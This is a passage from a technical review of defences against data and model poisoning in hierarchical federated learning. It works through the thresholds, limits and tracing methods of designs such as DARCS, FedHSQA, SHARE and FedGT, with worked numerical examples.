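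In the simulations, attackers started in the first round and never stopped, so a check for sudden changes would have little to detect in a vehicle that reversed every update. The ranking in step 1 may have mattered more, because it leaves out the least reliable quarter of the vehicles and only a fifth were attackers.

### When do the thresholds fail?

A Z-score of 3 is hard to reach in a small group, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation. Among n values, the highest possible Z-score is √(n − 1). With ten vehicles or fewer, it can't exceed 3, however large the malicious update is.

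Several attackers can also hide one another. If a fifth of the vehicles are attackers sending equally long updates, and the honest updates all have the same normal length, each attacker's Z-score is exactly 2, regardless of the number of vehicles or the boost. Attackers made up a fifth of the vehicles in the simulations, so the Z-score check could only detect them reliably in large clusters with few attackers.

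The cloud server runs similar checks on the edge aggregates. It computes a Z-score from each aggregate's distance to the global model, and compares the direction of each edge server's update with that of its previous one. A cross-cluster check is meant to detect colluding edge servers. The cloud server computes the average cosine similarity between each cluster's update and those of the other clusters, and blocks any cluster whose average is below 0.9.

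With a fixed threshold of 0.9, a single bad aggregate could get the honest clusters blocked too. Suppose there are ten clusters, nine with identical honest updates and one with a reversed update. Each honest cluster matches eight others and is opposite to one, so its average is

(8 × 1 − 1) / 9 = 0.78

The cloud server would block all ten. The honest clusters would pass only if there were at least 21 clusters, but the simulations had only 25 or 50 vehicles in total. Since DARCS performed well in those simulations, the code may have used a different rule from the published one. Comparing each cluster's average with the median of all the averages would work better as long as most clusters were honest.

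### How well did DARCS work?

HaghighiFard and Coleri simulated vehicles on a square kilometre of two-lane roads, training on non-IID shares of MNIST. The attackers added random noise to their updates, reversed them to raise the model's error, or did both.

Without attacks, accuracy was about 95%. DARCS stayed within 2–3% of this. Under the noise attack, accuracy fell by about 8% with a simpler defence that combined Z-scores and cosine similarity, 10% with cosine similarity alone and 12% with Z-scores alone. DARCS lost 5–7% without the cross-cluster check, so comparing edge aggregates with one another seemed to help.

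The evidence on training speed is weaker. The table shows how many rounds accuracy took to level off with 25 vehicles, a 100-metre radio range and the loosest of three definitions of levelling off.

| Attack | Undefended system, no attack | DARCS | Z-score and cosine | Cosine only | Z-score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 61 | 63 | 69 | 72 | 76 |
| Reversed updates | 53 | 55 | 57 | 68 | 74 |
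| Both | 62 | 65 | 70 | 74 | Never |

The first column of results covers runs with no attackers, so its three figures should be the same. They range from 53 to 62 rounds, which suggests that chance or some unreported difference between the runs can shift the result by nine rounds. DARCS beat the combined defence by less than that, only two to six rounds.

HaghighiFard and Coleri's main result is that DARCS cuts training time by 17.1%. In their summary, they report this figure for training under the combined attack, but it matches their results for the noise attack, where DARCS took 63 rounds and the Z-score defence took 76. In the journal version, published under the same title, the same two researchers (cited as Haghighifard and Ergen, 2026) give 17.1% as the maximum reduction and add that DARCS needs no more communication rounds than the clustered system it builds on.

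### Grouping similar clients

A filter can mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker. Two other designs sort clients into groups before they filter.

*Robust hierarchical federated learning with dual-layer filtering mechanism* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents DF-HFL, a method that clusters devices with similar estimated data distributions. It estimates each distribution with kernel density estimation, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through scattered samples. It then computes a density weight for each cluster and a local weight for each device, compares local with global weights, and uses a threshold to filter out anomalies. Mean filtering then reduces the effect of anomalous data on normal updates.

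Yang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, a heart-disease dataset and a bank-marketing dataset. It improved accuracy by 5.18% over plain averaging, 6.44% over Multi-Krum, 29.96% over a method called Random and 38.98% over Krum. Plain averaging was apparently the strongest of the four baselines, which suggests that the attacks were fairly mild or that Krum and Multi-Krum discarded too much honest data. The 5.18% gain is therefore more informative than the 38.98% one.

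Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues (2025) designed *SHIELD* to defend against an attacker who controls a set of clients. They report that it worked against several attack strategies, on datasets from different application areas, with a negligible effect on the model's normal performance. An earlier paper from the same institutions, *Robust Aggregation Technique Against Poisoning Attacks in Multi-Stage Federated Learning Applications* (2024), tested a three-layer defence in an augmented-reality application and varied where the malicious clients were placed.

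*Robust federated learning for resilient distributed networking*, the doctoral thesis of SHIELD's lead author, Siriwardhana, describes a two-stage hierarchical defence. Each edge server sorts its clients' updates into clusters, filters out outliers and aggregates each cluster. The cloud server then selects the best cluster to build the global model. The thesis also extends the method to hierarchies with more layers.

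Separate cluster aggregates could help the cloud server reject poisoned updates without losing honest ones. Suppose three of an edge server's ten clients are malicious and their updates are similar enough to form their own cluster. If the edge server sent one average of all ten, the cloud server would have to either accept the poison or reject the seven honest clients too. With two cluster aggregates, it can reject the three and keep the seven. On non-IID data, though, selecting only the best cluster may throw away what other honest clusters learned from examples that the best one lacks.

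### Sending suspect updates at lower precision

*FedHSQA* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines a defence with compression. Vehicles send full updates to a roadside unit, which acts as the edge server. The roadside unit compresses each update separately and forwards it, so the cloud server receives updates from all 50 vehicles instead of one aggregate from each of the five roadside units.

The cloud server averages the values in each layer of a vehicle's update and feeds these averages to a small neural network, which outputs an anomaly score for the vehicle. The server then converts the scores into probabilities qᵢ that add up to 1 across all vehicles, and gives each vehicle a weight proportional to 1 − qᵢ.

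This formula can fully exclude one vehicle, but it barely affects a large group. Suppose 15 of the 50 vehicles are anomalous and the network identifies them perfectly, giving each of them q = 1/15 and everyone else zero. The anomalous vehicles' combined share of the weight is then

15 × (1 − 1/15) / (50 − 1) = 14/49

This is 28.6%, compared with 30% if every vehicle had equal weight.

The roadside unit also uses the anomaly scores to set the precision of each vehicle's update, from 8 bits per parameter for the least suspicious vehicle to 1 bit for the most suspicious. Lower precision doesn't necessarily reduce the poison, because FedHSQA rounds numbers up or down at random so that they're correct on average. For example, if the only options are 0 and 1, it rounds 0.3 to 1 with a probability of 30%. A malicious update therefore keeps its average effect and gains some random noise.

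Each of the five roadside units handled ten vehicles, three of them anomalous. Xing and colleagues don't say what the anomalous vehicles did. The table gives the percentage accuracy after 100 rounds. FedProx and MOON are training methods designed for non-IID data, not defences against poisoning.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Street-view house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.6 | 70.0 | 86.1 |
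| FedProx | 87.9 | 70.0 | 84.2 |
| MOON | 91.2 | 70.1 | 88.7 |
| FedHSQA | 98.3 | 79.4 | 92.4 |

FedHSQA did best on every dataset. Its large advantage on MNIST depends partly on when training stops, because plain averaging was at 95.3% after 60 rounds and collapsed later. All the methods compared used the same compression, so the gains should come from the anomaly weights. It is hard to see how a cut from 30% to 28.6% could produce these gains, and the program may not have followed the published formula exactly.

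The detector seems good. After 100 rounds, a randomly chosen anomalous vehicle scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one 91% of the time on MNIST and about 99% on the other datasets. But the detector learns from labels that the roadside units supply, and Xing and colleagues don't explain how a roadside unit decides that a vehicle is anomalous. If the labels are already accurate, the cloud server could simply exclude the vehicles labelled anomalous.

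Xing and colleagues report that compression cut traffic about thirtyfold, which would mean roughly one bit per parameter if the originals used the usual 32 bits. In a separate test with 2 to 8 bits, the average was 7 bits, which would cut traffic less than fivefold. Accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.1% to 98.6% when the minimum was raised from 2 bits to 6. Lower precision therefore seems useful mainly for saving bandwidth, and the tests give little reason to think it protects the model.

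### Which servers must be honest?

No team appears to have tested any of these designs against a compromised edge server. DARCS comes closest, because its cloud server checks the edge aggregates and any vehicle can become an edge server. Some of the simulated attackers may have become edge servers, but HaghighiFard and Coleri don't report that case separately. Hongliang Zhou and colleagues warn that intermediate servers may be a threat, but they use the logarithm in RoHFL to defend against malicious vehicles.

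FedHSQA is especially vulnerable to a compromised roadside unit, which could replace the updates of all ten of its vehicles, a fifth of the total, and label honest vehicles as anomalous.

In the table, a dash means that the design's published summary leaves the point open.

| Design | Who may be malicious | Who must be honest | What the cloud server acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-HFL, Yujie Zhou and colleagues | Clients | Edge servers and cloud server | Nothing: it averages all edge aggregates equally |
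| RoHFL, Hongliang Zhou and colleagues | Vehicles; intermediate servers named as a possible threat | – | – |
| SHFL, Tavallaie and colleagues | Clients | Edge servers and cloud server | Edge aggregates |
| DARCS, HaghighiFard and Coleri | Vehicles, including some edge servers | Cloud server and most edge servers | Edge aggregates |
| DF-HFL, Yang and colleagues | Attackers who poison local data or transmitted models | – | – |
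| FedHSQA, Xing and colleagues | Vehicles | Roadside units and cloud server | Individual clients' updates |
| SHIELD, Siriwardhana and colleagues | Clients | – | Probably cluster aggregates from each edge server, as in Siriwardhana's thesis |

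## How can a poisoned edge be told from an honest edge with unusual data?

The cloud server often can't tell them apart from the edge aggregates alone. An honest edge server whose clients have rare data can send an aggregate that looks more suspicious than a carefully poisoned one. If the cloud server filters out unusual aggregates, it may keep the poisoned one and lose data that no other edge server has. Extra evidence can help, but each kind depends on an assumption that may fail specifically for honest edge servers with unusual data.

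### Why do honest edge aggregates differ?

The clients of one edge server are close together, so their data tend to be similar. Traffic cameras around a port record mostly lorries, while cameras around a school record mostly cars and bicycles. Averaging at the edge server cancels out the clients' individual differences but not what they have in common.

*Demystifying Why Local Aggregation Helps* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures disagreement as the average squared distance between the clients' gradients and the overall mean. It shows that this splits exactly into a part between edge servers and a part within them. Suppose four clients have gradients of 4, 4, −4 and −4, so the total disagreement is 16. If each of two edge servers has one client at 4 and one at −4, both edge averages are 0 and show the cloud server no disagreement. If similar clients share an edge server, the edge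 averages are 4 and −4, which show the cloud server all 16.

The differences also grow as the edge models drift apart between cloud rounds. Fang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Multi-Timescale Gradient Correction*, measured the effect with 100 clients and ten edge servers. The table shows how many cloud rounds plain averaging needed to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

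| Where the data differ | 10 edge rounds per cloud round | 20 edge rounds | 30 edge rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between clients of the same edge server | 144 | 105 | 83 |
| Between edge servers | 246 | 309 | 345 |
| Both | 363 | Over 500 | Over 500 |

When the edge servers had different data, training with extra edge rounds took more cloud rounds, even though the clients did up to three times as much work in each cloud round.

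Fang and colleagues reduce the drift by adding a correction to every training step, based partly on how far the edge model was from the global model at the end of the last cloud round. In the hardest case in the table, this cut the number of cloud rounds from over 500 to about 20. Poison should also be easier to spot when honest aggregates drift less, but the experiments included no attackers. The corrections could also repeat an attack. If poison shifts the global model by s, the corrections move every honest edge model by an extra s in the next cloud round, before honest training undoes any of it.

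### How can a filter make things worse?

Suppose ten edge servers with equal amounts of data each report one number. Eight honest servers report 1.0. Another honest server, whose clients have rare data, reports −1. The last server is compromised and reports 0.7. Ideally, the cloud server would compute the mean of the nine honest reports:

(8 × 1.0 − 1) / 9 = 0.778

| Rule | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
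| Plain mean of all ten | 0.770 | 0.008 |
| Remove the farthest report, then average | 0.967 | 0.189 |
| Remove the highest and lowest, then average | 0.963 | 0.185 |
| Median | 1.000 | 0.222 |

The rare report is 2 away from the majority and the poisoned one is only 0.3 away, so a filter based on distance removes the rare one first. Here the filter's error is 24 times the plain mean's. But the plain mean does well only because the poison is mild. If the compromised server had reported −20, the plain mean would be −1.3, and removing the farthest report would give exactly 0.778.

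Robust rules can do this damage even without an attacker. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit recogniser with 20 honest workers, making some digits much rarer than others. With non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The last three scores correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

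### How much error is unavoidable?

In the example, 0.967 is wrong only because the −1 is honest. If the −1 were poisoned and the 0.7 honest, the cloud server would have received the same ten numbers, but 0.967 would be exactly right.

Suppose the cloud server knows that one report is poisoned, but not which. The honest mean is 0.967 if the poisoned report is the −1, 0.778 if it is the 0.7, and 0.744 if it is one of the 1.0s. The midpoint between the highest and lowest of these means, 0.856, may be off by as much as 0.111, and no rule that uses only these reports can guarantee a smaller error.

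Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Let δ be the Byzantine share of the workers and ζ² the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean. For any training method, there are cases in which the final model's squared gradient, which would be zero at the best model, is at least of the order of δζ². The unavoidable error therefore grows with both the share of Byzantine workers and the disagreement among honest gradients.

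A simple case shows where δζ² comes from. Suppose a share δ of the workers report G and the rest report 0. The correct average is 0 if the workers reporting G are Byzantine, and δG if everyone is honest. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any estimate it makes is off by at least δG/2 in one of them. When everyone is honest, the variance of the reports is δ(1 − δ)G². If that variance is ζ², G is about ζ/√δ, and the squared error is at least about δζ²/4.

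The proof assumes smooth, bowl-shaped losses and a server whose only evidence comes from the workers. It describes a worst case, so results on a particular dataset may be better. But where the limit applies, more training or computing power won't remove it.

The same argument applies to edge servers if each server's loss is the average of its clients' losses. Grouping clients then changes both the share of bad inputs and how much the honest inputs differ from each other. In the earlier example, five malicious clients out of 100 contaminate about four of the ten edge aggregates. The table uses the sharper limit from Bareilles and colleagues, f / (n − 2f), multiplied by the honest variance, and counts every contaminated aggregate as Byzantine.

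| Inputs to the cloud server | Bad inputs | Honest variance | Smallest worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate client updates | 5 of 100 | ζ² | 0.06ζ² |
| Ten aggregates, clients mixed at random | 4 of 10 | About ζ²/10 | 0.2ζ² |
| Ten aggregates, similar clients together | 4 of 10 | ζ² | 2ζ² |

Averaging at the edge therefore weakens the guarantee even when the clients are well mixed, and weakens it far more when location determines their data. With one compromised edge server and no malicious clients, the last figure would be 0.125ζ².

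Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that the limit does not apply if a model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once and δ is small enough. Training can then reach the true optimum, because the honest gradients all shrink to zero near the solution and an attacker whose gradients do not shrink stands out. They argue that large neural networks typically fit the data this well. In a hierarchy, one model would have to fit every edge server's data, which is impossible if the same input has different right answers in different places, as it might in next-word prediction.

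### Which attacks hide in honest variation?

The simplest attack that looks honest is the mimic attack, in which every malicious worker copies the updates of one honest worker. Inspection can't find anything wrong with the copies because they match a real update. The harm comes from counting one worker's data several times. When Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 workers do this on non-IID digit data, accuracy was 37% with Krum and 64% with the coordinate-wise median, but 93% with plain averaging.

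Other attackers make harmful changes that are small enough to pass as honest. In the local model poisoning attack introduced by Minghong Fang and colleagues in 2019, attackers tailor their updates to the server's aggregation rule. Against Krum, for example, they look for a large harmful change that Krum would still select, then place their other updates close to it so that it appears to have honest neighbours. The attackers have to know the rule and coordinate.

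*XFED* (2026) describes an attack in which each malicious client works alone, uses past global models to estimate how much honest updates vary, and keeps its harmful change to about that size. Most of its tests used IID data, but one used motion-sensor recordings from the phones of 30 people, each of whom was a client. Six of the clients were malicious.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Points lost under attack |
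|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.0% | 60.1 |
| FLAME | 94.9% | 56.2 |
| FreqFed | 94.8% | 51.3 |
| SignGuard | 97.2% | 44.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.8% | 15.5 |
| Median | 94.3% | 12.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 96.5% | 10.5 |
| FoolsGold | 97.2% | 6.8 |
| FLTrust | 96.1% | 1.8 |

The newer filters FLAME, FreqFed and SignGuard, which look for outlying updates or patterns of change, did much worse than the median. *XFED* offers a plausible explanation. If a filter detects nothing odd about an update, it accepts all of it, whereas the median still limits the update's effect on each parameter.

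In theory, the attack should do more damage as honest clients differ more from one another, but the experiments don't clearly show this. On handwritten digits, the damage stayed about the same as the data became more non-IID. On shopping records, it fell, partly because the model was already less accurate without an attack.

### How do recent rules cope with non-IID data?

Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, proposes a rule that intervenes only when an update is clearly unusual. The server works as follows:

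1. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the clients' updates.
2. It measures each update's squared distance from that median.
3. It turns each squared distance into a score, which shows how far it is above the typical one, relative to how much they vary.
4. It gives full weight to updates that score 3 or less, and rapidly reduces the weight of higher-scoring ones.

If no update scores above 3, the rule gives the same result as plain averaging. Al-Masri tested the rule on non-IID CIFAR-10 images with ten clients, three of them Byzantine. The table shows the final accuracy in percent.

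| Method | Small hidden change | Reversed update | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 |
| Median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 |
| Geometric median | 60.9 | 60.2 | 72.6 |
| FedTether | 68.5 | 60.0 | 72.4 |

FedTether was at or near the top in every column. In a larger test with 50 clients and the hidden attack, it reached 60.1%, compared with 61.2% for plain averaging and 22.5% for Multi-Krum. Its advantage over the geometric median disappears when each rule is judged by its result under the most damaging attack, as González and colleagues recommend, because both then score about 60%.

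The hidden attack was also fairly weak, since plain averaging did as well as FedTether against it. But plain averaging lost 60 points to *XFED* on the sensor data. If an attack that strong kept every score at 3 or below, FedTether would behave exactly like plain averaging and give no protection. Al-Masri argues that an attacker who stays below the threshold can do only limited harm, because the update must resemble that of an unusual honest client. However, such an attacker can do more harm when honest clients vary a lot. The argument also covers only a single attacker, and colluding attackers could move the median.

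FedTether doesn't protect the rare edge server in the earlier example either. Suppose the eight ordinary reports are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which still average 1.0. The rare report of −1 scores about 85 and loses almost all its weight, while the poisoned report of 0.7 scores less than 0.5 and keeps all its weight. The result is again 0.967.

The tests of FedTether and *XFED* used one server. Ten clients match ten edge servers in number, but their updates haven't already been averaged, nor have they drifted apart over many edge rounds. SHFL's non-IID results are among the few from a system with edge servers. Defences are also hard to compare across papers because researchers use different datasets, attacks and ways of dividing the data, as Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*.

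### Does it help to mix or clip the inputs first?

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which puts the updates into small random groups and averages each group before applying a robust rule. The averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard honest updates. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose from 37% to 53% for Krum, from 64% to 79% for the coordinate-wise median and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median.

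Pairing edge servers has the same drawback as grouping clients, because it can raise the share of bad inputs. Three compromised edge servers out of ten can spoil three of the five pairs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences between updates at all, and finds that mixing each update with its nearest neighbours gives consistently lower errors.

Mixing works only if honest differences are spread widely enough for the mixtures to look alike, which isn't the case when a single edge server is rare. If the cloud server pairs the −1 report with a 1.0 and the 0.7 report with another 1.0, the pairs average 0, 0.85, 1, 1 and 1. Removing the farthest pair gives 0.963, almost the same as before. Nearest-neighbour mixing, configured for one attacker, turns the ten reports into nine values of 0.967 and one of 0.744, so their median is 0.967.

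Centred clipping does better here. The server starts from a guess, such as the previous result, and limits each report's distance from it. With a guess of 0.8 and a limit of 1, the rare report counts as −0.2 and the result is 0.85. The rare edge server therefore keeps some influence rather than none. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, centred clipping scored 91.5% under the mimic attack without mixing. But the right limit depends on how much honest updates vary, which the server doesn't know.

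### Can past behaviour or trusted data settle the question?

A server can also judge workers by their past updates. In Karimireddy and colleagues' method, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, which smooths out random noise and makes a small but constant bias easier to detect. Averaging doesn't remove lasting differences between workers, so an edge server with rare data looks unusual in every round, as does a steady attacker. Past updates are more useful for detecting an edge server that behaves well at first and then changes, as long as honest data don't also change suddenly.

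FoolsGold uses the record to give less weight to clients whose updates are too similar over time. It assumes that honest clients are diverse and that attackers resemble one another, so the eight honest servers in the example that all report 1.0 would look like colluding attackers. Its results against *XFED* were also uneven, with a loss of 6.8 points on the sensor data and 36 on handwritten digits.

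In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small, clean dataset and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches. This was the most reliable defence in the *XFED* tests, but it depends on how representative the server's data are. On the shopping records, replacing a balanced set of 100 examples with one in which 90% came from a single class lowered accuracy without an attack from 73.9% to 60.2% and raised the damage from the attack from 8.8 to 17.1 points.

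FLTrust gives no weight to an update that points away from the server's own, which is computed from trusted data. BR-DRAG, the method in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), instead bends each update towards the server's direction. With 30% of workers reversing their updates, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust on CIFAR-10 by 13.4 and 9.8 points at two levels of non-IID data. It kept learning even when 60% of the workers were malicious, because the server does not rely on an honest majority. These tests also used one server. Accuracy fell when the trusted dataset was smaller, contained corrupted examples or lacked three of the classes.

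BR-DRAG doesn't necessarily preserve rare data either. With the setting used in the attack tests, the cloud server substitutes its own update for one that points in exactly the opposite direction. If its trusted dataset lacks the rare cases, it can discard what an honest edge server learned from them. To judge that edge server fairly, the cloud server would need trusted examples from the same area, which federated learning normally leaves on the devices.

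## Can the cloud trace poison when it sees only aggregates?

The cloud server can trace poison to individual clients if the clients keep changing groups, because a client that repeatedly appears in suspicious aggregates is probably the cause. In most hierarchies, however, a client's location determines its edge server, so the groups stay the same and the cloud may be able to trace the poison only to an edge server. Changing the groups also weakens privacy, because a server can compare overlapping sums to work out what a single client sent.

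### Why do privacy and filtering conflict?

*LiBRA* (2026) points out that filters such as Krum compare clients' updates in pairs, so they need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. The cloud server has a similar problem even without cryptography, since it receives only one aggregate per edge server.

One compromise is to let the server learn the distances between updates but not the updates themselves, as Egger and Bitar (2025) do in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. The distances are enough to mix each update with its nearest neighbours and then run Krum. The protocol works if the number of clients is greater than both 3b and 2(z + b), where b clients are Byzantine and z clients collude to spy on the others. An edge server with ten clients could therefore tolerate b = 2 and z = 2. But each client's traffic grows with the square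 of the number of clients, so the method suits one small edge group better than a whole network.

*LiBRA* has each client send a short fingerprint for the server to compare instead. The fingerprint consists of C² output values, where C is the number of classes, so a digit recogniser needs only 100 numbers. It is useful only if it matches the update the client submits. The experiments used only IID data.

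### Random groups in SHARE

Velicheti and colleagues took a different approach in 2021 with SHARE (Secure Hierarchical Robust Aggregation). It uses a single server, and random groups of clients take the place of edge servers. Each training round works as follows:

1. The server sorts the clients at random into groups of equal size.
2. Each group runs secure aggregation, so the server learns only the group's average update.
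3. The server applies a robust aggregation rule to the group averages.
4. It regroups the clients at random and repeats steps 2 and 3 with the same updates. After R groupings, it averages the R results.

A rule that rejects a contaminated group also discards the updates of its honest members. Regrouping helps because those clients may land in a clean group next time.

Larger groups give each client more privacy, but a larger share of them will contain a malicious client. In the label-flipping test described earlier, with 12 malicious clients out of 60, random placement would contaminate 49% of groups of three, 75% of groups of six and 91% of groups of ten. With groups of three, the trimmed mean and Krum could handle having about half of their inputs contaminated, probably because label flipping is a mild attack.

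A rule called Zeno++ performed much better. It checks each group's average against a small dataset held by the server, so it doesn't need most groups to be clean. Under label flipping, it matched attack-free accuracy at every group size tested. Velicheti and colleagues also tried malicious clients that reversed their updates and multiplied them by 10 or 100. Grouping clients once was enough when groups were small and attackers few, but regrouping them raised accuracy when groups were large or attackers common.

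Regrouping also helped with non-IID data when there was no attack. With only two image classes per client, the median and Krum failed without regrouping but improved as R increased.

### What does regrouping reveal?

Suppose three clients hold secret numbers, and a server learns the sum for each pair: 10 for clients 1 and 2, 14 for clients 2 and 3, and 12 for clients 1 and 3. Adding the three sums gives 36, which counts every client twice, so the total for all three clients is 18. Client 3 therefore holds 18 − 10 = 8, client 1 holds 4 and client 2 holds 6. The server can work out every client's number by combining the sums, even though no single sum reveals any of them.

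SHARE has this problem because it reuses the same updates in every grouping. Most of its experiments used ten groupings per round. With 60 clients in groups of three, this gives the server 200 averages. Some are redundant because every grouping has the same total, but the server needs only 60 independent averages to work out all 60 updates. Ten random groupings would almost certainly provide them, so a curious server could recover every client's update.

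Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that the risk grows with R and report that a single grouping often gives good results. With a single grouping (R = 1), the server can't combine sums in this way within a round. SHARE's privacy claim is therefore much more convincing at R = 1 than at the setting used in most of its tests.

### How does tracing work?

SHARE rejects groups without trying to identify the malicious clients in them. To identify those clients, the server can keep a record of which clients were in the rejected groups.

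Suppose 100 clients form ten random cohorts of ten in every round, and five of the clients are malicious. A cohort is a group whose updates one edge server averages. Assume for now that the cloud server flags every contaminated cohort and no clean ones. It then flags a malicious client's cohort in every round. An honest client escapes only if all five malicious clients land elsewhere, which has a probability of

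(90/99) × (89/98) × (88/97) × (87/96) × (86/95) ≈ 0.614

The cloud server therefore flags an honest client's cohort about 38.6% of the time. After ten rounds, a malicious client has ten flags and an honest one has about 3.9 on average. The chance that a particular honest client also has ten is about 1 in 14,000. Five rounds wouldn't be enough, because on average 0.8 of the 95 honest clients would also have five flags.

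Detection errors narrow the gap between the flag counts of malicious and honest clients. If the cloud server flags 80% of contaminated cohorts and 10% of clean ones, a malicious client averages 8 flags in ten rounds and an honest one 3.7. Some honest clients now have more flags than some malicious ones, so any removal threshold will remove some honest clients or keep some malicious ones. The table assumes that errors are independent from round to round and that the cloud server removes clients only at the end.

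| Contaminated cohorts flagged | Clean cohorts flagged | Rounds | Flags needed for removal | Malicious clients removed, of 5 | Honest clients removed, of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 10% | 10 | 7 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 20% | 10 | 7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 10% | 30 | 19 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

More rounds can make up for random errors, but not for systematic ones. An honest client with very unusual data may make its cohort look suspicious every time, so it accumulates flags as an attacker would. An attacker whose poison always looks normal is flagged no more often than other clients.

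### The York University thesis

In *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Gouge (2025) built a system for tracing poison in hierarchical federated learning. Clients move to random cohorts in every round, and the cloud server examines only the edge aggregates.

The cloud server flags cohorts using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Gouge trains it on edge aggregates from a run without attackers. It learns to rebuild normal aggregates well, so a large error suggests poison. The method therefore needs a training period that the operator knows is free of attackers.

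The cloud server flags every cohort whose error is above the average for that round. It skips this step if the errors are no more spread out than in clean training, since otherwise it would flag some cohorts even when nobody was attacking.

A cloud server that flags cohorts with above-average error can miss mild contamination. Suppose three clean cohorts each have an error of 1, four cohorts with one attacker each have an error of 3, and three cohorts with several attackers each have an error of 9. The average is 4.2, so the server misses the four cohorts with a single attacker.

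### From flagged cohorts to excluded clients

Gouge has two ways to decide which clients to exclude. One is a scoring method that adds 1 to a client's score when the cloud server flags its cohort and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. A client is excluded once its score reaches a threshold.

Gouge sets the threshold so that an honest client has at most a 1% chance of landing in contaminated cohorts that many times in a row. For example, 30 attackers among 100 clients could contaminate at most 30 of the 50 two-client cohorts, so an honest client's worst-case chance of landing in a contaminated one is 0.6 per round. Since 0.6⁹ is just over 1%, the threshold is 10.

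This formula fails for larger cohorts. There are only 25 cohorts of four, so 30 attackers could contaminate all of them, and no threshold would be high enough. With random placement, an honest client would still share its cohort with an attacker 67% of the time in cohorts of four and 84% of the time in cohorts of six. Its score would tend to rise, and it could reach the threshold even if it weren't flagged every round. With cohorts of six, perfect flagging and a threshold of 10, the cloud server would exclude all the attackers after ten rounds, along with about 18% of the honest clients.

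An attacker can also keep its score low by attacking less often. In the earlier example with five malicious clients, if each attacked in a random fifth of the rounds, even a perfect detector would flag each one's cohort only about a quarter of the time. Their scores would fall, but a backdoor might still survive between attacks.

The Bayesian method estimates the odds that a client is malicious. It starts from the overall share of attackers, which the operator must know, and updates the odds after each round using two measures of the autoencoder's performance. Precision, P, is the share of flagged cohorts that are contaminated. Specificity, S, is the share of clean cohorts that the autoencoder doesn't flag. A flag multiplies the odds by P / (1 − S), and a round without a flag multiplies them by (1 − P) / S. After an initial period, the cloud server excludes any client whose odds exceed a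 threshold.

If P and S are both 0.9, each flag multiplies the odds by nine. This is too much, because the formula treats an honest client's cohort as if it were always clean. In the example with ten cohorts, if the cloud server flags 90% of contaminated cohorts and 10% of clean ones, a flag should multiply the odds by only

0.9 / (0.386 × 0.9 + 0.614 × 0.1) ≈ 2.2

Allowing for honest clients that share a cohort with an attacker would fix this, and it would matter most when attackers are common.

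### How well did the exclusions work?

Gouge simulated 100 clients with non-IID shares of MNIST, 30 of them malicious. The cohorts had two, four or six clients, or a random number from two to six. Attackers reversed their updates or added random noise. In every setting, both methods brought accuracy close to its level without an attack. They also did better than an older method adapted to drop flagged cohorts, which lets attackers return in the next round. The Bayesian method often removed more attackers than the scoring method, but Gouge notes that removing most of them can take a while.

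The thesis reports the share of attackers removed but not the share of honest clients removed by mistake. Its simulations also replace each excluded client with a new one. If the replacements are honest, removing an honest client barely lowers accuracy, so good accuracy doesn't show that the methods rarely make this mistake.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about errors. It uses group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four, and secure aggregation let the server see only each group's aggregate. The server tested the aggregates on 100 images of its own, then calculated which clients best explained the results. It did this only once during training.

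When attackers relabelled one class as another, the group tests were wrong 5% of the time on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on a set of skin-lesion photographs. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, when five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer. The FedGT row is for the version that was better at stopping the attack.

| Method | Horses classified as deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
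| No defence | 38.4 | 78.1 |
| Geometric median with secure aggregation | 25.2 | 79.7 |
| FedGT | 5.3 | 76.5 |
| Excluding exactly the five malicious clients | 3.7 | 80.5 |

FedGT nearly eliminated the attack but slightly lowered overall accuracy, presumably because the server also excluded honest clients. Honest clients varied more in the skin-lesion data, which came from different imaging systems. When five clients labelled melanomas as moles in this data, FedGT halved the attack's success but lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, from 60.3% with no defence to 54.9%. Xhemrishi and colleagues found that the server sometimes excluded honest clients with very unusual data.

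Group testing also needs some groups without attackers. If every group contains one, every test is positive and FedGT flags every client. This would often be a problem with only ten edge aggregates, because 20 malicious clients randomly placed among 100 contaminate nine of the aggregates on average.

### What if location fixes the groups?

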